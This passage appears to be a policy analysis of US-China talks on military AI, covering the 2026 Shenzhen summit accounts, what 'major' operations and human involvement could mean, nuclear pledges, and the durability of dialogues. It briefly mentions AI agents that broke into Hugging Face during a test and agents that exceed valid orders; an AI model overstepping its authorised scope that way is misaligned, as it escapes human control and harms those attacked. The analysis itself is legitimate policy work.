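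Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue. Both September texts committed the governments only to an "exchange", so they could count the leaders' conversation that month as meeting the commitment. The known result of the November exchange is therefore limited to what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November, which is unclear.

### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

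Trump, Bessent and the Chinese state news agency each described the AI part of the meeting in public.

| Account | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 19 November | "at least minimum guardrails" | SI in general |
| Trump, 20 November | "some joint guardrails, the two of us" | SI in general |
| Bessent, 20 November | SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Military use |
| Xinhua, 19 November | AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general |

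Trump told NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). KJZZ reports that he told reporters the next day that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He did not mention armed forces in that remark, and only Bessent described a military rule.

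The Chinese account differs in form as well as content. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the sentence on human control reports what Xi said the two countries should do. The agency reports only one thing that "the two sides agreed" on, an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It neither confirms nor denies Bessent's version.

Bessent had led the American side of the AI talks, so he was probably well informed, but he was also on television to present the president's trip as a success. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more and is much weaker in form, since nobody has published any wording that both governments accept.

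In May, the Chinese scholar Sun (2026) proposed in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the Lima principle be extended to other strategic weapons, but thought that unofficial talks should first work out the definition and scope. Six months later, Bessent announced a wider extension without a definition.

### What "major" and "involved" would have to mean

Udinmwen notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Officials could judge whether an operation is major by the size of the force involved or by the operation's effects, and the two tests often give different results.

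| Action by an AI system | Major by size of force? | Major by effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots down a surveillance drone | No | Usually not |
| Runs an air campaign of 1,000 strikes | Yes | Yes |
| Sinks a warship with one missile | No | Yes |
| Shuts off a city's electricity through a cyberattack | No | Yes |
| Disables a missile-warning satellite | No | Yes |

The test by effects is closer to the purpose of the rule, since a government under attack will react to the damage. But nobody knows the effects until afterwards, and an AI agent that has misjudged a situation may also misjudge how serious its own action will be. The two governments could avoid some of this difficulty by listing protected targets, such as warning satellites and power grids, and requiring that a person always decide whether to act against them.

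"Involved" could mean that a person approves a whole operation, approves each attack in it, or only watches and can intervene. In the air campaign above, a general might spend ten minutes approving the plan for all 1,000 strikes, whereas officers who spent ten minutes on each strike would need about 167 hours. An army could claim to follow the rule either way.

Bessent also gave a narrower version, quoted in The Straits Times, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would forbid a machine from starting a war by itself. It would do much less to prevent overreach, because an agent that exceeds its orders often begins with a valid order from a person. People at OpenAI launched the test from which the agents broke into Hugging Face. If a military cyber unit launched an operation in the same way and its agents then attacked the wrong country's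 network, a human would still have been involved in the launch.

A usurped command, such as an order an enemy officer sends with a stolen key, could pass the same test because a human gave it. To cover these cases, the rule would need to require approval from someone authorised to give it, and fresh approval when the target or the likely effects change.

Neither account mentions cyber operations. American officials might reasonably leave them out, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and China's Ministry of State Security also break into foreign networks, and a rule about military actions may not bind them. But a rule that left out cyber operations would miss some of the accidents that the incident channel is meant to handle.

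Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also thinks experts have not yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Such scenarios would be a sensible way to add detail to the Shenzhen understanding, since US and Chinese officials could agree on what should happen in a particular case even if they could not agree on a general definition of "major".

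### Russia and the nuclear pledges

Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen that day. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Global Times, 2026) covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but it does not mention AI.

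It also set no date for the dialogue. Putin said that the declaration's aims were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions in nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller. That refusal need not prevent talks about keeping AI out of launch decisions, because this would not require China to give up any warheads.

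Earlier nuclear statements went further on unauthorised action.

| Statement | Governments | Main commitment relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five-power statement, January 2022 | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France | Each intends to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use |
| Western commitment, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
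| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | None, apart from the promised dialogue on nuclear risks |

Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* reproduces the five-power statement in Spanish. It is the only text in the table in which Russia, China and the United States all address unauthorised use directly. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement. The invasion did not break the promise on unauthorised use, and all three governments may have kept it, but the statement provided no way to check. The Shenzhen declaration repeated the five-power statement's sentence about nuclear war but left out the one about national safeguards.

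The Western commitment is the most demanding for AI, because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision. Herbert Lin gives the example of a leader who decides on a launch knowing only what an automated system reports. This arrangement satisfies the Lima statement, but it would violate the Western commitment unless people also controlled the steps that produced the warning. In May 2024, an American arms control official asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment, and China partly did so in Lima.

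Russia does not appear to have made a similar public pledge about AI. Under its doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It wants to decide for itself what counts as human control of other weapons, and it voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Russia may still have a firm policy of keeping AI away from the launch decision, but it could change that policy without breaking a promise.

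Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, objects that even states that accept the principle have not held sustained talks on how to put it into practice. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), he suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI systems from taking actions that lead towards nuclear war. He also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools used in nuclear operations. The firebreaks would suit the dialogue promised in Shenzhen better than the reports, because each state could describe in general terms what it blocks, whereas a full list of tools might help an enemy find a weakness.

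### Taiwan and chips

The Shenzhen meeting did not test whether the AI dialogue can survive another quarrel over Taiwan. Trump had held back an arms package for the island worth about $14 billion, which he called a "very good negotiating chip", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. A sale of this kind had led China to suspend arms control talks in 2024, so the delay removed that source of conflict for a time. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Democrats in Congress were calling for the release of security aid to the island, and Trump's party had just lost control of Congress. If the sale goes ahead, Beijing will have to choose between suspending talks in its usual protest and keeping the AI channel open.

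The dispute over chips provided a test. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese firms can rent without importing. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI risks.

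In Geneva, by contrast, Chinese diplomats had used the AI talks to complain about chip controls. In 2026 the leaders may have had enough other business to keep AI and chip controls apart. They were also discussing tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods and a trade truce due to expire in January 2027, so Beijing had reasons besides AI to come to Shenzhen. This helps the AI dialogue while trade is going well, but could hurt it if the truce ends badly.

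Secrecy has caused less open conflict, but it already affects what the governments can agree on. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. If that is right, negotiators would have to discuss which uses to allow, and to do so they would need to reveal something about how their systems work. The Shenzhen understanding avoids this problem because it has no published details, but this also means that an officer in either army cannot look up what it requires.

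### Agreements that depend on two leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries were "never going to have a problem" while both men stayed in power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Close personal relations can help, since a leader can overrule a ministry that wants to cancel a meeting. But they are a poor basis for an incident channel, which has to work even when the leaders are angry with each other or one has left office, as Trump is due to do in January 2029.

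Leaders can also change their minds. In September Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and eight weeks later he wanted joint guardrails. In between, he replaced the White House's cyber director because of a series of technology outages in the United States. In Shenzhen he also said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because a rule for armed forces need not restrict companies. But the talk of winning a race makes it harder for American officials to offer any limit that a critic could describe as helping China, and Chinese officials may wonder which of Trump's statements to believe.

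Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and carry out what the leaders decide. This seems to describe the situation in November 2026. On the Chinese side, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University has recognised the gap too, telling Global Times that the two governments' working teams should now communicate more to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

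### What has outlasted a dispute

The maritime safety consultations between the US and Chinese armed forces, which began in 1998, have survived longest. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend them as a model for regular AI talks. They think such talks last when meetings follow a schedule, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

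| Arrangement | What tested it | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations | Visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the House, 2022 | Stopped for 20 months, then resumed |
| Arms control talks | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Suspended, with no known resumption |
| Geneva AI talks | Chip controls, change of president | No second round, but a new dialogue two years later |
| Lima statement | Taiwan, chip controls, change of president | Neither side has withdrawn it |
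| AI dialogue and incident channel | Chip rules of November 2026 | Still planned |

The Lima statement has the best record of the AI agreements. It has survived a change of US president, and in 2026 Xi was still calling for human control in broader terms. However, neither government has had to give anything up to keep it. It would be seriously tested if one of them began to fear that an attack could cut off its leaders before they could order retaliation. No such fear has become public since 2024.

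The maritime consultations give a rough idea of how reliable regular meetings might be. China cancelled them in August 2022 and resumed them in April 2024, so an AI incident at a random moment in the five years from 2022 to 2026 would have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the gap. The real risk is probably higher, because armed forces use more cyber agents and drones when relations are bad, which is also when Beijing tends to cancel meetings. A telephone line could stay open while meetings are suspended, but the Chinese military did not take the American call about the balloon in 2023.

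Civilian talks may recover sooner than military ones. In August 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change, which were unrelated to Taiwan, and three months later the two presidents agreed to resume them. That is one reason to run the incident channel through civilian technical staff, as Triolo suggests. But a civilian office may not know about an accident that an army wants to keep secret.
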